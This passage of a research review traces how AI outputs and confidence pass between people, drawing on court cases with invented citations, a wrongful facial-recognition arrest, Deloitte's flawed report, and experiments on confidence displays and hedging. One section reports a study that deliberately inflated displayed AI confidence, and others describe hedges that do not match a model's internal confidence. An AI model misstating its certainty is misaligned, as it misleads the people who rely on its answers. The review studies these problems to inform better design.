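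People may also be influenced by what they see their colleagues doing. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When they could see others accepting answers without checking, they checked less themselves, and this could tip the whole population into relying on the AI too much. Making the checking visible reversed the effect. Learning from peers' opinions brought people into agreement but did not by itself make them rely on the AI more. These results come from a computer model that did not include people's concern for their reputations.

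If the model is accurate and well calibrated, fading loses good information, because each person in the chain sticks too closely to their own guess. The director in the pump example would then be better off with the model's estimate of 163 and its 90% confidence than with a figure that three people had moved back towards 150.

### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have followed an AI's stated confidence through two or more people. Claims about whole chains therefore have to combine studies of single links with studies of chains that carried something other than an AI's confidence.

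Several studies come close to tracking an AI's stated confidence through a chain of people. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked stated certainty through relays, but only models passed the text on, and people read it at the end. Asking the last model to write for a human reader raised the average number of surviving details only from 8.7 to 8.8 out of 26. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes chains in which a person handled one of four stages of a story (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and AI handled the other three, but these chains carried fiction. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), a cascade analysis of AI credibility indicators on information that spreads online, is closer in subject, but these indicators rate other people's claims rather than express a model's confidence in its own answer.

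A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether confidence fades or grows along a chain. Researchers would give the first participants the same answers from a model, with a stated confidence of 60% for some and 90% for others. Each participant would write a note for a second person, who would write one for a third, and everyone would report an estimate and how sure they were. If half the readers gave an estimate before opening the note, the experiment could also show whether having a prior view protects the last person as much as it protects the first.

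## Chains on record in courts, policing and consulting

Court records show how AI output passed from person to person, because when the output turned out to be wrong, judges and lawsuits forced people to explain who had sent what to whom. The chains behind consulting reports are less well documented, and most of the evidence is in letters and emails that governments later released.

### Lacey v. State Farm

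In 2025, Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the company could withhold. Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed as special master to settle such disputes, asked each side for a short brief. His sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn statements, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), describe how AI research got into Lacey's brief.

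Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial and had little time. He used Google Gemini and two AI tools for lawyers, CoCounsel and one from Westlaw, to prepare an outline with case citations, which he emailed to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates on April 9. The associate turned it into a brief, both partners commented on it, and Ellis George filed it on April 14.

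| Person | Knew about the AI | Assumption about the outline's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | The people drafting the brief would check them |
| K&L Gates associate | No | Ellis George had already checked them |
| K&L Gates partner | No | Someone would check them before filing |

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, so he checked the cases he found himself but not Copeland's. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI research tools without special training, but that rule had no effect on research from another firm, and nobody asked Copeland how he had done his research.

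According to Ellis George, Copeland hedged by describing his notes as "not intended to be a guide". His colleagues could infer from this that the arguments were provisional, but not that an AI might have made up the cases. A legal citation also gives readers little reason to doubt it, since a case name with a volume and page number looks the same whether or not the case exists. Copeland could not say afterwards whether a tool had invented the material or he had copied it wrongly.

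Wilner found the problem by looking up decisions that seemed to support Lacey's side strongly. One case did not exist, and a long quotation did not appear in the case cited for it. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. Two hours later they filed a new version without those two passages, which they said had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later said he had thought that only the two passages were wrong, probably because of problems with formatting and uploading the brief. The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner demanded sworn explanations.

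State Farm's lawyers had no chance to catch the errors in a reply, because both sides filed at the same time and Wilner had not asked for replies. He wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that the invented material almost ended up in a judicial order. If it had, later readers would have seen it endorsed by a judge. He threw out Lacey's briefs, refused the disclosure she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

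### United States v. Cohen

Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, was on supervised release after a prison sentence. In November 2023, his own lawyer, David Schwartz, asked a court to end the supervision early and cited three appeal decisions that did not exist. The judge, Furman (2024), in *Opinion and Order*, set out how this happened:

1. Schwartz sent Cohen a draft, and Cohen showed it to another lawyer, E. Danya Perry.
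2. Perry suggested citing a few cases in which courts had ended supervision early. Cohen passed this on to Schwartz.
3. Cohen got three cases with summaries from Google's chatbot Bard and emailed them to Schwartz.
4. Schwartz assumed that Perry had found them and put them in the motion without looking them up.
5. The government's lawyers opposed the motion but did not notice that the cases were fake.
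6. Perry, who had since joined the case, could not find the decisions and told the court.

Cohen said he had taken Bard for a "super-charged search engine" and had trusted Schwartz to check what it gave him. Schwartz thought Bard's citations came from Perry, whose reputation he trusted. But the ABA Journal's *Fake citations in legal brief were generated by Google Bard AI program* reports that Perry had given only "very cursory notes" on an early draft that did not contain the citations. Perry was well placed to catch the error because she knew she hadn't supplied the cases.

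Schwartz said he would have researched the cases if he had known they came from Cohen, and Furman believed him. This is unusually direct evidence that whether people check a claim can depend on who they think it came from. But it is one man's account of what he would have done, given while he faced possible sanctions.

Furman cites press coverage from Bard's launch that described pop-ups and a notice under the text box warning that Bard could be wrong. Such a warning applies equally to every answer and is left out when someone copies the answer into an email.

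Furman called the mistake negligent, perhaps grossly so, but found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions. He also noted that the cases seemed to support an uncontroversial point, that judges sometimes end supervision early. Perry cited real cases for the same point. In Lacey, too, the lawyers said that most of the false citations accompanied correct statements of law. Readers have little reason to look up support for something they already believe, which may be why so many professionals missed these errors.

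### Williams v. Detroit

People pass on results from facial recognition software much as they pass on those from a language model, though the technologies differ. The software compares a face in a picture with a database and lists possible matches, usually with a score for each. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing five watches, a crime he did not commit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) traces the case from the software to the arrest. The complaint is Williams's account, and its details were never tested at trial because the city settled in 2024.

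| Date in 2019 | Hand-off | What the next person did not get |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | State police send Detroit a report naming Williams as a lead | The match score and the other possible matches |
| July 30 | Detective Donald Bussa shows six photos to a security contractor, who picks Williams | A procedure run by someone who didn't know the suspect |
| July 30 | Bussa writes a warrant request | The warning on the report, and the fact that the contractor was not an eyewitness |
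| July 31 to August 25 | A prosecutor and then a magistrate approve the request | The shop's video |

The report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause for an arrest, and the words "investigative lead only" were in red. But Bussa's request said that facial recognition "came back with a hit". Detroit's police chief at the time later estimated that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. That figure is rough, but it suggests how much "hit" overstated the result.

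In the experiments by Graeber and colleagues, people retold forecasts aloud from memory, but Bussa's request shows that doubts can also disappear in writing. According to the complaint, he left things out deliberately or recklessly. If so, a reminder like the one in those experiments might not have helped.

The magistrate appeared to have two pieces of evidence, a computer match and a witness who recognised Williams. Both came from the same dark, blurry video. The witness, a contractor, had not been in the shop and had never seen the thief in person. She compared the six photos with a still she had brought. A detective had already told her that facial recognition had found a match.

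The line-up would have been weak evidence even without that remark, because the software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 10% chance before the line-up that Williams was the thief, and an 80% chance that the contractor would pick him if he was. If police had chosen an innocent man at random, she would pick him one time in six by guessing. If the software chose an innocent man for his resemblance to the thief, she might pick him 60% of the time.

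| How the suspect got into the line-up | Odds after she picks him | Chance that he is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.167) = 0.53 | 35% |
| Chosen for resemblance | (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.6) = 0.15 | 13% |

A prosecutor who doesn't know how the suspect was selected could easily mistake the second line-up for the first. The later approvals added even less, because the supervisor, the prosecutor and the magistrate all relied on Bussa's description. The supervisor who signed the request mainly did administrative work and had no experience of investigations.

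There was independent evidence. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the shop did not want its employees to appear in court, and Bussa tried and failed to arrange a line-up with them. Police also had a licence plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and it had no connection to Williams. Williams was in his car on the way home from work at the time of the theft, but nobody asked where he had been.

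After the arrest, officers showed Williams the still, and he held it up next to his face. The officers could see that it showed someone else, but said they had no authority to let him go. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest.

The settlement addresses the problem of dependent evidence. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police may no longer hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead, or arrest someone because of a line-up that directly follows a search. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongful-arrest suit go ahead and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). That looser rule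 might not have protected Williams, because Bussa could have answered that the contractor corroborated the match by picking out the same man.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces conditions on unemployment payments. A document released by the Australian Department of Finance describes the job as an "independent assurance review", which included comparing the system's code with the law. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited research papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

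Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the false references and told the press. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* show that a journalist sent the department a list of errors in August and that the department forwarded it to Deloitte, which confirmed that some references were wrong.

A corrected version appeared in October, and its methodology section now disclosed the use of AI. The passage quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a press story, says that the firm had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted. This does not show that the department knew the report contained AI output. Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the head of the department. According to CFO Dive, the firm also repaid over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000.

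Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have looked up the references. But the department was paying Deloitte to do the checking, and few clients expect to check their auditor's work. The record is also less complete than in the court cases. Deloitte's staff did not have to explain under oath who ran the model, who read its output and who approved the text, so those steps remain unclear.

Other consulting cases have the same gap. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, says that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, blamed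 AI hallucinations. An outsider's judgment of the text can't show who gave what to whom.

### Which mechanisms were at work

| Mechanism | Lacey | Cohen | Williams | Deloitte Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself had no hedge | Yes | Yes | No, it had a clear warning | Yes |
| The AI's name was lost | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, until the revision |
| Trust in a colleague or firm replaced a check | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the warrant request | Probably |
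| False corroboration | No | No | Yes | No sign of it |

Misplaced trust is the most common mechanism in these cases. The trust was often reasonable given what each person knew. The K&L Gates associate, for example, had good reason to think well of Ellis George, but he was applying an opinion of lawyers' research to research done by a machine.

Telling colleagues about the AI might have prevented the two legal failures. Copeland said he should have told them, and Schwartz said he would have checked if he had known the true source. But in Detroit, everyone from the contractor to the magistrate knew about the facial recognition, and that did not prevent the failure.

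Stated confidence clearly grew only in the Detroit case, where a lead came to be called a hit. The false citations in the other cases looked completely certain from the start, but they gained authority. Under the federal rule that Wilner applied, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. A judge therefore has a formal reason to trust a citation in a brief, whereas a chatbot's answer comes with no such certification.

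### Why the cases can't show how common such failures are

These cases are on record because somebody caught the error. There is no court order when a colleague looks up a false citation and deletes it, or when the AI is right, so the cases are a poor guide to how often people check. Every case includes at least one skipped check, because a proper check would have stopped the error before it became a case. The K&L Gates associate did verify the legal cases he had found himself, but this is known only because other citations in the same brief were false.

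The record also omits errors that nobody caught, so the true number of failures could be much higher. The recorded errors were fairly easy to prove, since anyone can check whether a court decision exists, and Williams could hold a photograph next to his face. A pump forecast that turns out wrong leaves no such proof.

Counts of wrongful arrests have the same limits. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen linked to facial recognition in recent years. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of the people arrested were guilty.

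A better sample would start from every use of the tool, whatever the outcome. The Detroit settlement, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), requires something close to this. The police department must review its log of facial recognition requests since February 2017, find every case in which an arrest or a warrant followed a lead, and establish whether officers used a line-up. This audit can include chains that worked. To measure how often the chains failed, auditors would also need to know which of the people arrested were guilty.

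## Showing confidence as numbers or highlights

A false legal citation looks just like a real one, and the 163 in the pump forecast looks the same whether the model was sure of it or guessing. A confidence display (a number, bar, colour or highlight showing how sure a model is) could make that difference visible. In experiments, people respond to such displays, but the displays have rarely made their answers more accurate.

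### How a system produces the display

| Display | What the system does | How the pump forecast might look |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage or bar | Asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, or counts how often repeated answers agree | 163 pumps, 90% |
| High, medium or low | Sorts the percentage into bands that a designer has chosen | 163 pumps, high confidence |
| Confidence per claim | Splits the answer into claims and asks the model about each one | Orders will keep rising, 95%; both contracts will renew, 60% |
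| Highlighted words | Colours the words that had a low probability when the model wrote them | "163" in red |

The simplest way to get a percentage from a model is to ask for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 70 defined as "moderately confident". According to the paper, the resulting numbers track the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

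A system can also ask a model the same question repeatedly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer. It then compared two measures of confidence: the average percentage the model stated when it gave that answer, and how far the 20 answers agreed. The stated percentages had the better Brier score after a statistical correction called isotonic regression, which replaces each raw number with the accuracy observed at about that level on earlier questions, without reversing the order of the numbers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) applied the same correction to a rain-forecasting model, which cut the average calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

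A high-medium-low label is quicker to read but hides differences within each band. If "high" starts at 80%, answers at 81% and 99% look the same.

Highlights use the probabilities of individual tokens. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) scored each word by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If a word's three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the display would show 24% uncertainty. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used fixed cut-offs instead, with strong red for probabilities below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. Both versions show where the model might have written something else, which could be a different fact or only a synonym, and an unmarked word or number could still be wrong.

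### An early test of percentages

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested a display with well-calibrated numbers. The 72 participants predicted incomes, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. Some saw a message that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

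As intended, participants who saw the message switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. But the message did not detectably improve the accuracy of participants' final predictions.

Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were difficult for both the AI and the participants. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. Participants therefore gained nothing by relying on their own judgment when the AI's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already, so there were few errors to correct. A confidence display might help more if users have information the AI lacks. The researchers tried to create this situation by withholding a person's marital status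 from the AI, but the AI was almost as accurate without it, and the participants' extra information made no significant difference.

### Bars, reasoning steps and highlighted words

Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays at three levels of detail. They asked 192 people in the US, most of them graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants saw an answer to each question that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, and four of the eight answers were right. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search the web. Everyone read the same text, but each of the four groups of 48 had a different display.

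| | No display | Bar for the whole answer | Score for each reasoning step | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Opened a link | 56% | No clear change | 32%* | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No clear change | 25%* | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Right answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

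(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no display.)

Highlights made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling which ones were right. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Since half the AI's answers were wrong, the two changes cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the highlights worked as local reassurance, since a reader who sees a few red words may assume that the rest of the text is safe.

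The scores for reasoning steps appeared in a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. People who saw this diagram agreed with the AI no more often than the group with no display, but they did much less outside checking. They seem to have treated studying the diagram as a form of checking. But the scores came from the model that wrote the answer, so they were not independent evidence. An analyst who studied such a diagram and told the director "I went through the reasoning" would make the forecast sound better tested than it was.

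The single bar made people less sure of their own answers but didn't clearly change how often they agreed or checked. That could be useful in a chain, since the next person hears how confident the user is but doesn't see the bar.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and used different calculations. It also used the overconfident scores that current systems tend to produce, and more accurate scores might have helped people more.

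### Rejecting good advice along with bad

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often. One group saw plain advice, and the others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that participants had to work out the answer from the reasoning.

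The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice conflicted with their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Rejected unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62%* |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63%* |

Highlights helped people resist bad advice, but they also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, although the drop from 66% to 52% could be due to chance. People who saw the reminder were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as unhelpful advice, the best ratio of any group, compared with 1.17 times for those who saw plain advice. None of the changes improved this ratio on the bean estimates, and none reliably improved final accuracy on either task.

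A one-sentence warning is easy to add, but a broader review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. Source links worked more reliably, probably because they make checking easier, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked promising. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

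On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they made the right decision. Within the separate groups, this difference was statistically significant only for people who saw highlights. Someone who has just made the wrong decision about an answer may therefore describe it to a colleague more confidently.

Highlights made people more likely to agree with the AI in one experiment and more likely to resist it in the other. This may be because participants saw the AI's answer at different points. Bo and colleagues' participants already had an answer, so red words gave them a reason to keep it. The participants with medical questions saw the AI's answer from the start and may have had no answer of their own to return to. The tasks and the highlights also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

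### Questions the model is unsure about

A low confidence score is most useful if a person can do better than the model on that question. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, drawn from sets on expert knowledge, factual research, long documents and deception. People working alone got 28.4% of these right and the AI got 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they got 38.3% right.

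That was only 0.6 points better than the AI alone, and most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to anchor on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

The researchers also used confidence scores to choose between the AI's answer and the majority answer from a group of people on each question. On a wider set of 952 questions, this raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the scores were poor at identifying those. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were not experts, and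 specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

### Inflating the number on purpose

If people discount an AI's advice, a display could compensate by overstating the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues had used to compare AI and human labels. They first collected thousands of responses to honest advice and trained a model to predict how people would react to a given confidence level. They then used it to find the best values of a and b in this formula:

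log odds shown = a × honest log odds + b

The log odds here are for the answer the AI favours. A larger a raises the displayed confidence, and b sets its minimum. For example, if a and b are both 1, the display never shows less than 73%.

The inflated numbers improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with British participants on paintings and cities, people who saw inflated confidence were 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw honest confidence. The advice was right on 89% of those questions, much more often than people were on their own, so pushing them towards it usually helped. The gains were smaller on tasks where the advice was less accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

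Understating confidence has the opposite effect. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people ignored useful advice more often when the AI was underconfident, so the AI improved their accuracy less.

Nizri and colleagues based their adjustment on prospect theory, according to which people making risky decisions treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values they used, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and a displayed 10% like about 17%, so they pushed the numbers towards the extremes to cancel the distortion. In experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, with 325 participants in total, calibrating the model barely changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Adjusting the calibrated numbers made decisions follow them significantly more closely, although people didn't report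 trusting the system more. This measure doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

### What happens when someone forwards an inflated number

Suppose an AI's answer has an honest 80% chance of being right. A user with no view of their own gives the AI's log odds half their proper weight, so an honest display would leave the user only 67% sure. The display can correct for this:

1. The odds for 80% are 4 to 1.
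2. Doubling the log odds squares the odds, which makes them 16 to 1.
3. The display therefore shows 16 / 17, or 94%.
4. The user halves the log odds, which brings the odds back to 4 to 1, and is 80% sure.

The user now has the right level of confidence, but copies "94%" into a memo. A manager who believes the number will be 94% sure of an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. If the manager's rule is to skip the backup plan when the risk of failure is below 10%, the company will have no backup against a 20% risk. If a second colleague forwards the same 94% and the manager mistakes it for independent evidence, the manager could become more than 99% sure.

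The right amount of inflation depends on the reader. The table shows the same calculation for the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for fact-checkers and radiologists, again assuming the reader has no other evidence.

| Weight the reader gives the AI's log odds | Display that leaves the reader 80% sure | Overconfidence if the next person believes the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (fact-checkers) | 85% | 5 points |
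| 0.5 (the example above) | 94% | 14 points |
| 0.26 (radiologists) | 99.5% | 19.5 points |

A display can be adjusted for a known user, but not for the unknown readers of the memo. The users who discount confidence most would need the most inflated numbers, which are also the most dangerous to forward. The experiments on inflated confidence stopped at the first user, so the effect on later readers is calculated, not measured. A user who discounts an uninflated number will make less use of good advice, but the number means the same thing to everyone who reads it.

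### Why a calibrated number can still mislead

Even a well-calibrated probability describes a group of answers and gives little information about any one of them. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each option. One of the models, Jev, assigned a probability of 1.00 to 728 answers in Portuguese, of which 724 were right. Jev rounds its probabilities, so 1.00 can mean 99.5%, and the result is consistent with good calibration. But someone who received one of the four wrong answers would have seen it presented as completely certain.

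A model that is well calibrated on average can also be badly calibrated on a particular topic. After correction, another model in the same audit had an average calibration error of 4.5 points overall but 31 points on questions about dates and times. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. If it gives 80% confidence for every answer and gets 60 of 100 citations and all of 100 capitals right, it is perfectly calibrated on average. A lawyer who uses it only for citations would see 80% confidence on each one, but 40% of them would be wrong.

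One response is to calibrate separately within groups of similar questions and answers (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024, *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*). The percentage then means more to someone who asks one kind of question, but the developer needs enough past answers in each group to check it. A company that makes one pump forecast a year may never have enough past answers.

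Calibration can also fail when the questions change. For English, Brom and Li set a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of Jev's answers should be right. The same threshold reliably met that target in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to make such thresholds miss their targets.

Users then have to combine the number with what they know. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some situations, even a fully rational person can't make the best decisions from calibrated confidence scores. The problem disappears if the AI's confidence fits the user's own, which roughly means that when both are surer something will happen, it must be at least as likely to happen. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that people can learn more efficiently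 how best to use the advice when this fit is perfect.

The pump forecast shows why a percentage alone may be hard to combine with other knowledge. A sales veteran who hears that one contract is in trouble should lower the model's 90%, but can't tell by how much, because the percentage doesn't show whether the model already allowed for that risk.

Adding an explanation doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time themselves after seeing its answers. Explanations then made them more confident without making them more accurate. Participants who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when the two conflicted.

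### Getting the display into the memo

Most displays would be lost as soon as someone passed the answer on. A bar stays behind in the chat window, and highlights disappear when someone retypes a sentence or pastes it as plain text. A percentage is easy to copy, but people retelling information in the experiment by Graeber and colleagues usually left it out.

A confidence display would probably have to be part of the text to survive copying. It would have to include exactly what the percentage applies to and how earlier percentages turned out, along with the details any useful AI label needs, such as the model's name and main assumption. For the pump forecast, the copied text might read: "153 to 173 pumps (model's estimate, 90% sure; 7 of its last 10 such ranges were right; assumes both contracts renew)." This record is invented, and ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration well, but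 7 out of 10 would at least give the director a reason not to take the 90% literally.

Putting the range first may help, because a manager who shortens the line to "153 to 173 pumps" still passes on some uncertainty. The analyst's own figure of 155 would need a separate line, without the 90%. The program could add the model's line automatically whenever someone copies the answer, so the analyst wouldn't have to remember it, but the manager could still cut it.

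## Putting uncertainty into words

Most confidence displays disappear when someone copies an answer, but a doubt written into the answer can stay in the copy. The pump model could have written, "Probably about 163, but only if both contracts renew." This is verbalised uncertainty, which a model expresses in its own sentences, including "I don't know". It helps only if the words match the model's confidence and readers understand them as the model uses them. Experiments have found problems with both.

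### Checking whether a model means its hedges

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call uncertainty faithful when the model's wording matches its internal confidence. A faithful "I'm certain" means the model would probably give the same answer again, and a faithful "I'm not sure" means it might well give a different one. Calibration is a separate standard that compares the model's stated confidence with the facts. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle, and always sounds certain, is faithful but wrong. Yona and colleagues think faithfulness is the more achievable goal, since a model can report its confidence without having the right answer.

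To measure the match, researchers score both sides from 0 to 1. A second language model usually rates how decisive the wording sounds, using examples based on people's ratings of similar phrases. For internal confidence, researchers often use the agreement among the model's repeated answers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, then use this formula:

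faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose the pump model writes "I'm fairly confident it's 163", which has a decisiveness of 0.8. If only four of ten repeated answers are compatible with 163, the statement's faithfulness is 1 − |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.6. Writing "163" without a hedge would have a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.4.

### From too few hedges to unreliable ones

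In 2023, the main problem was that models rarely hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Without special instructions, at most about 5% of the answers contained any phrase of certainty or doubt. When prompted for reasoning, a level of certainty or both, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. These phrases therefore carried some information, but "I'm confident" implies an accuracy much higher than 53%.

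Newer models hedge more readily when told to, so it matters more what their hedges mean. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so a regular user could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. For example, if "I think" appeared in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its value would be 0.6.

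They then checked how well these values predicted the model's internal confidence on new questions. The table shows the average error for five of the models. The last column shows how consistently a model ranked its hedges across datasets, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Consistency of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
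| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

A reader who learned what probability "likely" stands for in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would be off by about 26 points on another kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were low, but its hedges all had nearly the same value, so they were easy to predict and not very informative.

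The consistent rankings came largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan included only sentences with a hedge, the figure fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses. Larger models used their hedges more consistently, but the values of those hedges were closer together.

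Better prompts have had mixed results. *MetaFaith* (2025) introduced prompts meant to match a model's wording to its internal confidence, for example by telling the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. When Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the values of different hedges moved even closer together.

Training a model to reason at length can change its tone without changing its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two small open models with versions further trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5's wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93. The retrained models wrote more hesitations and corrections, which a user reading the reasoning could easily mistake for real doubt. Prompts that had helped ordinary models made almost no difference to the faithfulness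 of reasoning models.

These results depend on how researchers measure internal confidence. Gani and colleagues measured it in three ways on the same texts. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. They also scored the steps of the models' reasoning, but an analyst would normally pass on only the final answer.

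### What readers take from an answer

Readers can't see a model's internal confidence, so they judge it from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost this way. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

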